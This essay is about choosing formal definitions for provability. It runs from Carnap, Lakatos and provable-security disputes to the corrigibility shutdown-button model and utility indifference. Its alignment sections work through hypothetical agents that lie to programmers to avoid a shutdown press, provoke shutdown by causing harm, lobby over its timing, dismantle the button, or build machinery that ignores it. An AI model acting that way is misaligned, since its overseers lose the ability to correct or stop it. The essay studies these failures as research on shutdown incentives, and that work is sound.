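# Formal definitions chosen because theorems can be proved about them

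## When a formal definition fits the concept it is meant to capture

Formalization replaces an informal concept or claim with a mathematically exact one. Economists formalize welfare, logicians formalize truth and computer scientists formalize privacy, which lets them calculate and prove things that ordinary words leave open to dispute. But several exact definitions usually fit an informal concept more or less well, and researchers often pick the one about which they can prove a clean theorem. The theorem is true of the definition, and how much it reveals about the concept depends on how well the two match.

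The problem is directly relevant to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their makers and users intend. Alignment researchers have formally defined accepting shutdown, causing side effects and seeking power, and have proved theorems about all three. The problem may matter more as AI systems take over some proof writing.

In a village of ten households, nine earn 30,000 a year and the tenth earns 1,030,000. The median income is 30,000 and the mean is 130,000. Most people would say that the median better describes what a typical household earns, since no household earns anything near 130,000. But the mean is easier to prove theorems about. For example, the mean income of two villages together can be calculated from their separate means and sizes, and no such rule exists for medians. So a researcher who wants theorems about typical income has a reason to define "typical"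 as the mean. The theorems will be correct, but they will mislead readers who take them to be about ordinary households.

### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the classic account of such replacements in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). In the procedure he called explication, an exact concept (the explicatum) replaces a vague one (the explicandum) for some purpose. Before constructing the explicatum, the researcher uses examples and counterexamples to clarify which use of the word is meant, such as "true" as in a true sentence rather than a true friend.

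Carnap then set four criteria for a good replacement. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, goes through them with one of Carnap's own examples, the replacement of "warmer", judged by touch, with temperature:

- Similarity: in most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one. Things that feel warmer mostly have a higher temperature.
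- Exactness: explicit rules govern the new concept and tie it to a connected system of other concepts. Thermometers supply the rules for temperature.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept enters into many general statements. Temperature figures in the ideal gas law, and "warmer" does not.
- Simplicity: the definition, and the laws in which it figures, are simple. Carnap ranked this below the other three.

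All four requirements come in degrees, and no replacement is correct in the way that an answer to a sum is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, stresses that two exact versions of one concept can exist side by side for different purposes. Explication does not have to be mathematical. Carnap mostly worked with formal methods, but Brun (2016) notes that he did not count them among the general features of the procedure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the 2006 definition of "planet" as a largely unproblematic example. The International Astronomical Union required that a planet orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Eight of the nine familiar planets met all three conditions, and Pluto failed the last.

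Carnap wrote that when a precise concept replaces an everyday one, close similarity between them "is not required, and considerable differences are permitted". His example was the word "fish", which once covered whales and much else that lives in water. Zoologists replaced this everyday concept with a narrower one, which Carnap labelled *Piscis*, covering cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. The two do not coincide even roughly. Zoologists accepted the mismatch because animals with gills and cold blood have much else in common, so many more general laws hold of *Piscis* than of "things that swim in the sea".

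The American logician W. V. Quine proposed a test, which Carnap later took up, for whether a formal definition is close enough to the original concept. The researcher looks at what people use the concept for, states this as explicit conditions, and accepts any definition that meets them. Quine's example was the ordered pair, such as the coordinates of a point on a map. The only condition a definition of pairs must meet is that (x, y) equals (z, w) exactly when x equals z and y equals w. The Polish mathematician Kazimierz Kuratowski defined (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. People don't ordinarily think of map coordinates as a set of sets, but the definition meets the condition, so mathematicians can use it for everything they use pairs for.

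Kuratowski's definition of the ordered pair (x, y) as {{x}, {x, y}} lets one prove that {x} is a member of the pair. This result is an accident of his choice. If we define the pair as {{y}, {x, y}} instead, two pairs are still equal exactly when their first members are equal and their second members are equal, but the theorem fails whenever x and y differ. A definition can therefore work well for one class of theorems and mislead on another. It makes sense to ask first what a formal definition will be used for, and to call it faithful when it agrees with the informal concept on the cases that matter for that use.

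Carnap measured the fruitfulness of a concept in empirical science by laws, and that of a logical concept by theorems. By this measure, a researcher who prefers one definition over another because more theorems follow from it is doing what Carnap recommended. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Carnap did not explain how to count laws or theorems, and trivial changes turn any one of them into infinitely many. The number of theorems alone cannot distinguish a deep concept from one that merely makes proofs easy.

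Exactness can help separate concepts that share a word, as Carnap's work on confirmation shows. He distinguished two exact senses in which evidence can confirm a hypothesis. Evidence E confirms hypothesis H absolutely if the probability of H given E exceeds some threshold, P(H | E) > t. It confirms H incrementally if it raises the probability of H, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Evidence can easily do one without the other. For example, someone holds one ticket in a lottery of a thousand and learns that the winner is among ten tickets, including hers. The probability that she loses falls from 0.999 to 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the news confirms in the absolute sense that she loses, but counts against it in the incremental sense.

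Distinguishing incremental from absolute confirmation resolves a paradox. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that plausible assumptions about confirmation lead to the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. In outline, one such argument begins with evidence E, which raises the probability of "E and H" for any H, because learning E establishes one of the compound's two parts. Evidence that makes a statement probable makes its consequences at least as probable, and H is a consequence of "E and H". Therefore E confirms H. The first step uses incremental confirmation and the second uses absolute confirmation, and the argument seems to work only because the word "confirmation" covers both. People had long used the word without noticing this ambiguity, and it took exact definitions to reveal it.

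### Strawson's objection

The philosopher P. F. Strawson made the best-known attack on explication in 1963. He wrote that to lay down rules for an exact scientific concept "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared the method to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder illustrates the argument behind the slogan with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing is both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to side with either of them, so the plate appears to be neither warm nor cold nor anything of the kind, which is hard to accept. Replacing "warm" and "cold" with temperature removes the puzzle, because a thermometer can measure the plate's temperature and at least one of the two has misjudged it. But this doesn't explain what was wrong with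 the original reasoning or why it looked convincing. The puzzle went away because the new concept serves a narrower purpose than the old one.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs, while special jobs call for special tools such as the microtome, which cuts slices thin enough for a microscope. A bacteriologist who uses a microtome is not dodging the question of how to use a pocketknife. He also held that many philosophical puzzles come from vague language, so a puzzle that vanishes when restated exactly was never a real one.

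Patrick Maher, who defends explication, thinks the pocketknife comparison misses Strawson's point. A different tool can help the bacteriologist, whose problem is not about the pocketknife, but it does not help Strawson's philosopher, who wants to understand the everyday concept itself.

Both sides have a point, and which of them applies depends on what the researcher set out to learn. Astronomers wanted a principled way to sort objects in the solar system, so they lost little by abandoning the everyday idea of a planet. Alignment researchers are mostly in the same position, because they care much more about whether a machine will resist being switched off than about what English speakers mean by "resist". Carnap's defence therefore covers them, as long as the exact concept still picks out the behaviour that worried them.

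Maher also describes how a result about the exact concept can support a claim about the informal one. If the two have agreed in known cases, that is some reason to expect them to agree in a new one. The researcher can also translate the proof back into ordinary terms and check whether it is still convincing. Pinder observes that such reasoning requires keeping both concepts in order to compare them. Strawson made a related point about definitions built to stay close to the original concept. He argued that when such definitions clear up a problem, most of the credit belongs to the informal remarks that explain how the new concept relates to the old. Those remarks are outside the formal system, so no proof inside the system can show that they are correct.

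### The paradox of adequate formalization

Two of Carnap's criteria, similarity and fruitfulness, are in tension. *Two conceptions of criteria of adequacy for formalization* (2014), by the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, compares Carnap's criteria with those of the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who gave an exact definition of truth in the 1930s. Tarski required a definition to be formally correct, meaning exact and well constructed, and materially adequate, meaning that it captured the core of the informal notion. For truth, he fixed that core in advance by requiring an adequate definition to imply every statement on the pattern of "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Carnap's similarity resembles material adequacy, but his fruitfulness has no counterpart in Tarski. Fruitfulness creates the tension because a formalization is more fruitful the more it reveals beyond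 what the informal concept already showed.

Dutilh Novaes later developed this point with Erich Reck, and they call the result the paradox of adequate formalization. A definition has to match an informal concept to count as a formalization of it, but it also has to differ from the concept to yield anything new. If it differs too much, Strawson's complaint applies again. The problem descends from the paradox of analysis, which C. H. Langford raised in a 1942 essay on G. E. Moore. According to that paradox, an analysis teaches nothing if it is identical to the concept, and is wrong if it is not.

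In their example from the history of logic, each step added exactness but left out arguments that people had been using. Debaters in Plato's Academy argued by deduction, but also by analogy, by example and by generalizing from cases. Aristotle's definition of a deduction kept only arguments whose conclusions follow by necessity. His formal system narrowed these further to arguments with two premises built from sentences such as "All A are B" or "Some A are not B".

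Dutilh Novaes and Reck still see value in formalizing. Like Carnap, they give up the demand for identity, put fruitfulness first, and still require some similarity. They also give fruitfulness a psychological meaning, treating a formalism as a tool that frees its user from bad habits of thought. Their evidence comes from simple prediction formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies comparing such formulas with expert judgment. In a typical study, counsellors predicted the grades of first-year students after a 45-minute interview. They also had each student's school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test did better than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

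The evidence is good, but it carries over only in part. A formula that predicts grades can be checked against the actual grades at the end of the year and changed if it predicts badly. Many definitions can't be checked this way. If someone defines "power" in a way that misses what people fear about powerful machines, no exam result will expose the mistake, and the theorems can still be proved. Putting fruitfulness first is therefore much safer where observations can regularly be used to correct the definition than where only the mathematics can. The tension can also be read as an ordinary trade-off between criteria. On either reading, someone has to judge how much similarity to give up, and for what.

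### Valid, faithful and useful

It is easy to confuse whether a proof is valid, whether a definition is faithful, and whether a definition is useful. A proof is valid when its conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions. A definition is faithful when it agrees with the informal concept on the cases that matter for its use, and useful when it lets people do something they could not do before.

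A proof can be valid, and the definition it starts from faithful or useful, independently of one another. In the village example, the rule for combining the means of two villages has a valid proof, but the mean is an unfaithful definition of typical income. The mean is still useful, because a tax office can multiply it by the number of households to get the village's total income. Readers go wrong when they treat one of these properties as evidence for another, especially when they take a valid proof as support for the definition it starts from. Checking the proof more carefully doesn't show whether the definition is faithful.

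### The vocabulary of states, rewards and utilities

Most of the formal work on AI alignment discussed below uses the same few mathematical terms. The basic model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which describes an agent whose actions move it between states. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the states might be the hall, the kitchen and its charging dock. From the hall it can go to the kitchen or the dock, from either of those it can return to the hall, and it can always stay put. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, so how the robot reached the hall doesn't affect where it can go next. If an action might fail, the model gives a probability for each possible next state.

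A reward function assigns a number to each state. Suppose the robot receives 1 for every step it spends in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected total reward. Here the optimal policy is to go to the kitchen and stay there. Because a total over endless steps can grow without limit, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its size and a reward two steps away for 0.81. Starting from the hall, the best the robot can do is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which adds up to 9, the optimal value of the hall. Moving the reward to the dock changes the optimal policy, although the rooms and available moves stay the same.

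A utility function similarly assigns values to whole outcomes instead of single steps. Suppose a thorough clean has a utility of 10 if it succeeds and 0 if the robot jams, with even odds, while a quick clean always has a utility of 6. The expected utility of the thorough clean is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the quick one. In these models, "agent", "reward" and "utility" are names for parts of a calculation. Applying the models to a real AI system requires the separate assumption that it behaves like such an agent.

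Some of the newer work also relies on proof assistants such as Lean, which are programs that check whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the stated definitions and axioms by fixed logical rules. They do not check whether those definitions match the concepts their author had in mind.

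## How the wish for a theorem changes a definition

Definitions usually move away from their concepts gradually, as researchers make a series of small choices, most of them reasonable. The result is drift, a growing gap between a concept and the definitions that stand in for it. Drift happens because people choose definitions for what they can prove with them. For example, suppose a researcher wants to prove something about whether a walk-in clinic with one doctor treats its patients promptly.

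### From a concept to a summary

The researcher first picks a setting in which proofs are possible. Real patients arrive in bunches, and some give up and go home. The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, omits both facts. It assumes that patients arrive at random at a constant average rate, that the doctor sees them in order of arrival, and that consultations vary randomly in length. If a patients arrive per hour on average and the doctor can see d per hour, the average wait is a / (d × (d − a)) hours. With four arrivals an hour and a doctor who can see five, that is 4/5 of an hour, or 48 minutes. Such a setting is harmless when the omitted features barely affect the answer, but misleading if the question was about them. The choice of setting can also steer a field. The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) observed in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* that when a powerful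 new method appears, researchers turn to the problems it can handle and neglect or even forget the rest.

Next, the researcher replaces a hard quantity with an easier one. Whether a clinic is prompt depends on who waits, how long and in how much pain, while the average wait is a single number with a formula. Using the average does no harm when it improves along with promptness, as it does in this model. Raising the doctor's capacity from five patients an hour to six cuts the average wait to 20 minutes and the share of patients who wait more than an hour from about 29% to about 9%. The replacement misleads when someone can improve the easier quantity without improving the one it replaced. A doctor who always takes the quickest case next lowers the average, but a patient with a complicated problem may wait all day while newcomers go ahead.

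The proof also needs the arrival rate to stay constant, nobody to leave the queue, and the doctor to be able to see more patients per hour than arrive. Such conditions are harmless when people can check them and the cases they exclude are rare or unimportant, but they distort when they exclude the cases that raised the question. Suppose eight patients an hour arrive between nine and eleven and nobody comes between eleven and one. The average over the four hours is still four an hour, but by eleven the doctor has seen ten patients and six are waiting. The formula does not cover this rush, which is probably what patients complain about.

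The researcher also keeps the ordinary word, and calls a clinic "prompt" if its average wait is under 30 minutes. This is harmless if readers remember the technical sense, as physicists do when they agree that someone holding a heavy suitcase motionless does no "work". It misleads when people go back to using the word in its ordinary sense. Lakatos complained that some philosophers stated something true of formal systems, applied it to "mathematics" on the grounds that mathematics consists of formal systems, and then used the word in its ordinary sense. He quoted Quine's remark that a mathematician finds a proof by insight and luck, but that other mathematicians can then check it. Checking is mechanical within a formal system, but Lakatos objected that in ordinary mathematics people sometimes take decades to find a mistake.

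Finally, someone summarizes the result and drops the conditions. "With constant arrivals of four an hour, and if nobody leaves, a doctor who can see six patients an hour keeps the average wait under 30 minutes" becomes "six patients an hour is enough for a prompt clinic". This summary is harmless if its readers know the conditions and can tell whether they hold, but it misleads a manager who sets the staffing without knowing there were any. The proof can't prevent this, because the conditions are dropped after it is finished.

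### Euler's formula and the meaning of "polyhedron"

Lakatos used the history of a formula about solids to show that adding conditions can ruin a concept or improve it. In ordinary geometry, a polyhedron is a solid with flat faces and straight edges, such as a cube or a pyramid. In 1750 the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler noticed that the number of corners, or vertices (V), minus the number of edges (E), plus the number of faces (F), always seemed to be 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and for a square pyramid, 5 − 8 + 5 = 2.

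Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof of Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, in 1811. A hollow cube made of thin rubber can illustrate it. Cutting out one face and stretching the rest flat leaves 8 vertices, 12 edges and 5 faces, so V − E + F = 1. Drawing a diagonal across each of the five faces adds one edge and one face each time, so the total is still 1 (8 − 17 + 10). The ten triangles are then removed one at a time, working in from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total doesn't change. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the face that was cut out gives 2.

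The proof fails for some polyhedra, although it seems to work for any. In 1812–13 the Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier described one such exception, a cube with a closed cubic hole inside it. He got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, where he saw opaque crystals enclosed in translucent ones. The outer and inner surfaces each have 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. Cauchy's proof breaks down at its first step, because removing one face does not allow the rest to be stretched flat.

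Lakatos told the story as a classroom dialogue, with the real mathematicians in the footnotes. A pupil called Delta refuses to give up the theorem and changes the definition instead. The hollow cube fits the class's first definition of a polyhedron, "a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces", so Delta replies that a polyhedron was always a surface, not a solid, and that the hollow cube is really two polyhedra. Classmates then find new counterexamples, some made from tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces), and Delta adds a clause to exclude each one.

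| Counterexample | V − E + F | Delta's new clause |
|---|---|---|
| Cube with a closed cubic hole | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | A polyhedron is a surface, so this is two polyhedra |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 | Exactly two faces meet at every edge |
| Two tetrahedra joined at a vertex | 7 − 12 + 8 = 3 | A path leads from any face to any other without passing through a vertex |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Through every point in space, some plane cuts the object in a single polygon |

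Lakatos named this method monster-barring, because Delta dismisses each counterexample as a monster. Real mathematicians made these moves too, though in a less tidy order than in the classroom. In 1890 E. de Jonquières maintained that Cauchy's proof had removed all doubt about the formula, and used the first and last clauses in the table to dismiss Lhuilier's examples. Lakatos pointed out that the last clause also excludes some indented solids with no tunnel through them. Another pupil sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as any system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. The theorem would then be true by definition, and nobody could learn anything about solids from it.

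In the next instalment, *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, a pupil suggests restricting the theorem to convex polyhedra, which have no dents, tunnels or cavities. This is more honest than monster-barring, since the pupil admits that the original claim was false and states the restriction openly. But it excludes too many polyhedra that satisfy the formula, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2). The restriction also has little to do with the proof, so it does not explain why the formula holds where it does.

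Lakatos preferred to find the step of the proof that a counterexample breaks and make that step a condition. The picture frame cannot be stretched flat after losing a face, so the teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if it can be stretched flat in this way. A pupil answers with a small cube sitting in the middle of a larger cube's top. This object is simple, but 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 rather than 2. The larger cube's top face is now a ring, and a line drawn from its inner edge to its outer edge does not cut it in two. The line adds an edge without adding a face, so the second step of the proof fails. The teacher therefore adds the condition that every line drawn between corners of a face must divide it, and calls such faces "simply connected". The theorem now covers simple polyhedra with simply connected faces. Lakatos called concepts that come out of a proof in this way proof-generated.

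Delta and the teacher both added conditions after seeing counterexamples. Lakatos thought the teacher's conditions were better because they bring in new objects as well as excluding old ones. Cauchy's proof does not require flat faces or straight edges, so the formula also holds for an inflated football with the classic pattern of 12 pentagons and 20 hexagons (60 − 90 + 32 = 2), and for a globe divided into countries, provided that no country surrounds another. Italy breaks this condition because it surrounds San Marino, which makes it a ring. Euler would not have called a football a polyhedron, but the proof-generated concept shows that footballs and cubes obey the formula for the same reason, which Delta's clauses could not have shown.

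*Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes a further test from Lakatos. Mathematicians look for the new concept in the proofs of other theorems, and if it turns up at "the crossroads of different proofs" it is probably important. Uniform convergence, his other main example, passes this test. In 1821 Cauchy claimed that every convergent infinite sum of continuous functions is continuous. This is false, and in 1847 Philipp Seidel found the condition hidden in Cauchy's proof, roughly that the sum must approach its limit at a common pace everywhere. Mathematicians now also use this condition to justify integrating an infinite sum one term at a time.

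A concept can pass this test without resembling the one people started with. One of Lakatos's pupils warns that anyone who keeps the word "polyhedron" for the new concept should remember that it "no longer denotes what it set out to denote". Lakatos accepted this. He rejected the idea, which he associated with Carnap, that researchers should clarify their concepts before they start, and he thought that proofs and counterexamples clarified them better. The change was good for geometers because they got a deeper theorem and nobody was relying on the old meaning of "polyhedron" for protection.

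### The dispute over provable security

Cryptographers publish proofs that a protocol, a set of rules by which devices exchange messages, is "secure", and companies rely on that word when they build the protocol into their products. According to Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, such a proof needs an exact description of the protocol, a definition of what an adversary wants and can do, and explicit assumptions, such as that nobody can quickly factor very large numbers. The proof shows that if an adversary could succeed, one of the assumptions would be false.

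The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticized this practice since 2004. In the paper that began the dispute, *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often has limited relevance to security and leads to misleading papers. In *Another look at security definitions* (2013), they concluded that even elegant definitions fail to cover many types of attack.

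A theorem can make a gap in a definition look harmless. A message authentication code is a short tag that lets a receiver detect whether anyone has altered a message. By the usual definition, a scheme is secure if an adversary who can get valid tags for messages of its choice still can't forge a tag for a new one. Real adversaries can also send guesses to the receiver and see which ones it rejects. Mihir Bellare, Oded Goldreich and Anton Mityagin proved that this extra ability does not help an adversary forge tags, which seems to justify leaving it out of the definition. But other researchers found a practical attack that measures how long the receiver takes to check each guess. The theorem's model includes the receiver's answers but not how long they take. A designer who works from the shorter definition has no reason to think about the receiver's timing.

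Designers may also change the protocol itself to suit the proof. Koblitz and Menezes report that Hugo Krawczyk, while designing a variant of an existing protocol, left out a check on incoming keys because his proof seemed to work without it. The original designers had included the check to stop a known attack. Krawczyk's proof had flaws, and the attack worked on some versions of the new protocol.

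Their fullest example is Bluetooth. Two devices that want to share a secret key each choose a secret number and use it to compute a point on a curve, with an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. They exchange points, and each combines its own secret number with the point it received to get the same key. An intruder might tamper with the points on the way, so each device also computes a six-digit number from the two x-coordinates and some random values, and the owner confirms that the numbers on the two screens match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this method is secure.

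Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann broke it. Their intruder changes both y-coordinates to zero and leaves the x-coordinates alone. The six-digit numbers still match, because the devices compute them without using y. Adding a point with y = 0 to itself gives the curve's equivalent of zero, so multiplying such a point by a device's secret number also gives zero if that number is even. Both secret numbers are even a quarter of the time, and in many products both devices then end up with the key 0, which the intruder knows.

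Lindell's proof had missed this because it treated the points as elements of an abstract group, which can be added but have no coordinates. In his version, the devices therefore computed the six-digit number from the whole points instead of from x alone. Any change to y would then have changed the number, and the owner would almost certainly have noticed. The problem came from his move to a setting where the proof was easier but the detail the attack depended on did not exist, rather than from his definition of security.

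After the first of these critiques appeared online, Goldreich, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006). He argued that modern cryptographers define what they want before they construct anything. They imagine an ideal system, such as a private channel that no adversary can reach, and require the real system to be as good. At that stage it is often unclear whether anything can satisfy the definition. His example was the zero-knowledge proof, by which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When researchers first defined it, they wondered whether such proofs existed for any hard problem. They later showed that they do, if some processes are easy to carry out but hard to reverse. People who choose definitions to make theorems easy to prove are not usually left unsure whether anything satisfies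 them, so the example is good evidence against the charge, at least for the best work in the field.

Goldreich agreed that cryptographers had proved worthless schemes "secure", and he blamed the definitions. Some texts required only that an adversary be unable to find the secret key, so a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted would qualify. Others required that an adversary be unable to recover the whole message, so a scheme could encrypt the second half and leave the first half readable. He wanted more rigour in definitions as well as in proofs. He added that designers cannot rely on intuition instead, because adversaries look for attacks that the designers did not imagine.

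Koblitz and Menezes agree with Goldreich that a valid proof from a bad definition protects nobody. They disagree about how often careful people can write a good definition. Koblitz and Menezes are more doubtful, and the record gives them some support. In 2009 Bellare and two colleagues found discrepancies in a standard definition of secure encryption that was thought to be settled. But it took rigorous analysis to find them, as Goldreich would have expected. Neither side counted cases. Koblitz and Menezes collected failures, which can't show how many attacks the proofs prevented. Goldreich asserted, without giving figures, that schemes designed by intuition had failed far more often.

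Koblitz and Menezes also accept that proofs are useful. Proofs rule out whole classes of attack, and a failed step sometimes points to a real weakness that the designer can fix. Lakatos admired something similar in the case of Euler's formula, where a failed proof step led to a better concept. However, Lakatos's teacher changed the claim to fit the solids, while Lindell's proof covered a protocol that nobody was using.

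### When a simplified model is a first step

People usually defend an unrealistic definition by saying that research has to start somewhere. Physicists first worked out how objects fall without air. Their formula gives a fall time of about two seconds for any object dropped from 20 metres, which is nearly right for a stone but badly wrong for a feather. They then added air resistance. Alignment researchers defend many of their models the same way.

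Lakatos gave a version of this defence. A mathematician might prove Euler's formula for convex polyhedra only, then go back over the proof, notice that it never uses convexity, and restate the theorem with the conditions the proof does use. The teacher in his dialogue finds nothing wrong with this, because the mathematician treats the restriction as temporary and goes on to test whether it is needed.

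Goldreich's essay describes one case where the defence works and another where he thought it had failed. Theorists usually call a computation feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length 128, both 128² (about 16,000 steps) and 128¹⁰ (about 10²¹ steps) count as feasible, but only the first is practical. Goldreich considered this convention safe because it is inessential. Anyone who needs the exact running time can work it out from the proof, although the result is more cumbersome.

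Goldreich was much harsher about the random oracle model. Many protocols use a hash function, a public procedure that turns any message into a short string. In this model, cryptographers pretend that the function gives a completely random answer to each new message, which no real hash function does. Goldreich thought the model was useful as a sanity check, but people had begun to treat a proof in it as evidence that the real protocol was secure. He compared it to the bronze serpent in the Bible, which Moses made to cure snakebite and King Hezekiah smashed centuries later because people had started to worship it. Koblitz and Menezes are more tolerant of random oracles, and think assumptions like Lindell's abstract group have a worse record.

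A simplified model is therefore a defensible first step if someone can remove the simplification, or at least estimate how much it changes the answer, and if the people who rely on the result know its conditions in the meantime. The researcher with the clinic could meet this standard by simulating the morning rush and telling the manager how much longer patients wait. The standard is harder to meet when the proof depends on the simplification and there is no other way to study the case without it.

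## Utility indifference as a definition of accepting shutdown

In 2015 nobody had an AI system that could seriously resist its makers, so researchers who wanted to know whether such a system would let people switch it off had to start with a simplified model. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, built the one that most later work starts from. They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. At the least, a corrigible system would:

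- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive its makers;
- repair broken safety measures, or at least report them;
- keep its makers able to correct it, and build new systems only if those are corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues expected most capable systems to lack these traits. A system that maximizes a utility function usually scores higher if it keeps running and nobody changes the function, a claim that other researchers later tried to prove. Soares and colleagues doubted that penalizing deception would solve this, and compared the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The system would still gain by misleading people, so it would have a reason to look for ways to do so that the formal definition of "deception" had missed.

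They wrote that they would ideally want a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed", but they were not close to formalizing one. They studied a shutdown button instead, as a small problem they could state exactly. They did not expect anyone to attach such buttons to real systems, and thought the eventual theory of corrigibility would probably look nothing like their model.

### The shutdown model and its five requirements

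The model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function, U_N, which is their first attempt to state their goals and may be wrong. They also have a shutdown utility function, U_S, which gives a high score for shutting down safely. The task is to combine the two into one function that meets five requirements:

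- Shutdown: the agent has reason to shut down once the programmers press the button.
- No prevention: it has no reason to stop them from pressing it.
- No provocation: it has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- Inheritance: it has reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- Normal work: otherwise it maximizes U_N.

This list is already narrower than the informal concept. It doesn't require the agent to repair or report a broken button, and an agent could deceive its makers about anything unrelated to the button and still meet all five requirements.

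The obvious way to combine the functions, scoring the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if someone does, can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutdown is worth 2, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent expects 6. If lying to the programmers lowers the chance to 10% but reduces the value of normal work by 1, the agent expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it lies. Making shutdown more attractive reverses the problem. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent expects 15 if it leaves the button alone and 18.9 if it raises the chance of a press to 90%, again reducing the value of normal work by 1. Soares and colleagues warned that such an agent might do harm on purpose to make people press the button.

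Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) simulates this balancing problem with an agent that runs a car factory and gets 2 units of utility for each petrol car. When people decide that petrol car production should stop, they press a button. After that, the agent loses 2 units for each petrol car and gains utility only from electric cars. The agent can divert some of its production into lobbying for an earlier or later press. When each electric car was worth 1 or 1.5 units after the press, the agent lobbied for delay. At 2.5 or more, it lobbied for an earlier press. Among the values Holtman tried, only a value of exactly 2 led to no lobbying.

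An agent has no reason to interfere with its shutdown button if being shut down is worth exactly as much to it as its normal work. To set the value of shutdown this way, somebody would have to know the value of the normal work before starting the agent, and that value could change while the agent was running. If the agent then won a lottery that made its normal work worth more, it would have a reason to prevent the button from being pressed.

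### How the compensating term works

Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the 2015 model, had proposed a remedy in 2010. People had suggested giving an AI system the false belief that nobody would ever press the button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, thought it dangerous to give a possible superintelligence false beliefs. He changed what the system values instead, so that it does equally well whether or not the shutdown happens. He called this utility indifference. In the three-step model the combined function is:

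- U = U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U = U_S + f(a), if someone does
- f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here a is the agent's first action, and E[U_N | no press, a] is the expected value of U_N if the agent takes that action and nobody presses the button. The term f(a) adds the value of the normal work the agent loses and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. The formula recalculates f(a) for each action, so a lottery win would raise it.

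If normal work is worth 10 under U_N and shutdown is worth 2 under U_S, the compensation is 8. The agent gets 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 + 8 = 10 if someone does, so it expects 10 whatever the chance of a press. A lie that loses it 1 would lower its expectation to 9, so it doesn't lie. After a press, the compensation is fixed and only U_S still depends on what the agent does next, so it shuts down. Soares and colleagues proved these results in general, including that the agent will not give up any amount of U_N, however small, to change the chance of a press.

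Suppose the button contains parts that the agent could use in its work, and that taking them is worth 0.1. The agent expects a utility of 10 if it leaves the button alone and 10.1 if it dismantles it, so it dismantles the button. It is still indifferent to whether the button is pressed, but its makers can no longer turn it off. Armstrong wrote that the AI "may dismantle it if the AI needs extra raw materials", and that indifference had to be combined with more active measures.

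Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page on a wiki about AI alignment, uses the same term for the goal of building an agent that also wants to preserve the shutdown switch. So "utility indifference" can mean either a formula or a goal that the formula doesn't achieve, and a reader who knows the wiki's sense could easily think the theorems prove more than they do.

### What the 2015 paper proved against it

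Soares and colleagues also proved that their formula fails the inheritance requirement. In their example, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose making the machinery stop when someone presses the button lowers utility by 0.1, and U_S is −100 if the machinery keeps running after a press.

| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
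| U_N without a press | 10 | 10.1 |
| U_S after a press | 2 | −100 |
| Compensation | 8 | 110.1 |
| Total after a press | 10 | 10.1 |

The agent saves the 0.1 because the compensation cancels the penalty for machinery that won't stop, however large that penalty is. The theorem shows that the agent has no incentive to spend resources on manipulating the button, but for the same reason it has no incentive to spend them on making the button work. Soares and colleagues traced the failure to a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that acts exactly like a U_N maximizer until someone presses the button cannot also spend resources on obeying a later press.

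They added that Armstrong's version avoided this failure but still led the agent to take bad gambles. Armstrong was less sure that it avoided the failure. He acknowledged that his agent might not preserve the machinery for updating its values, or might build other agents without it, but he thought a small change might fix this.

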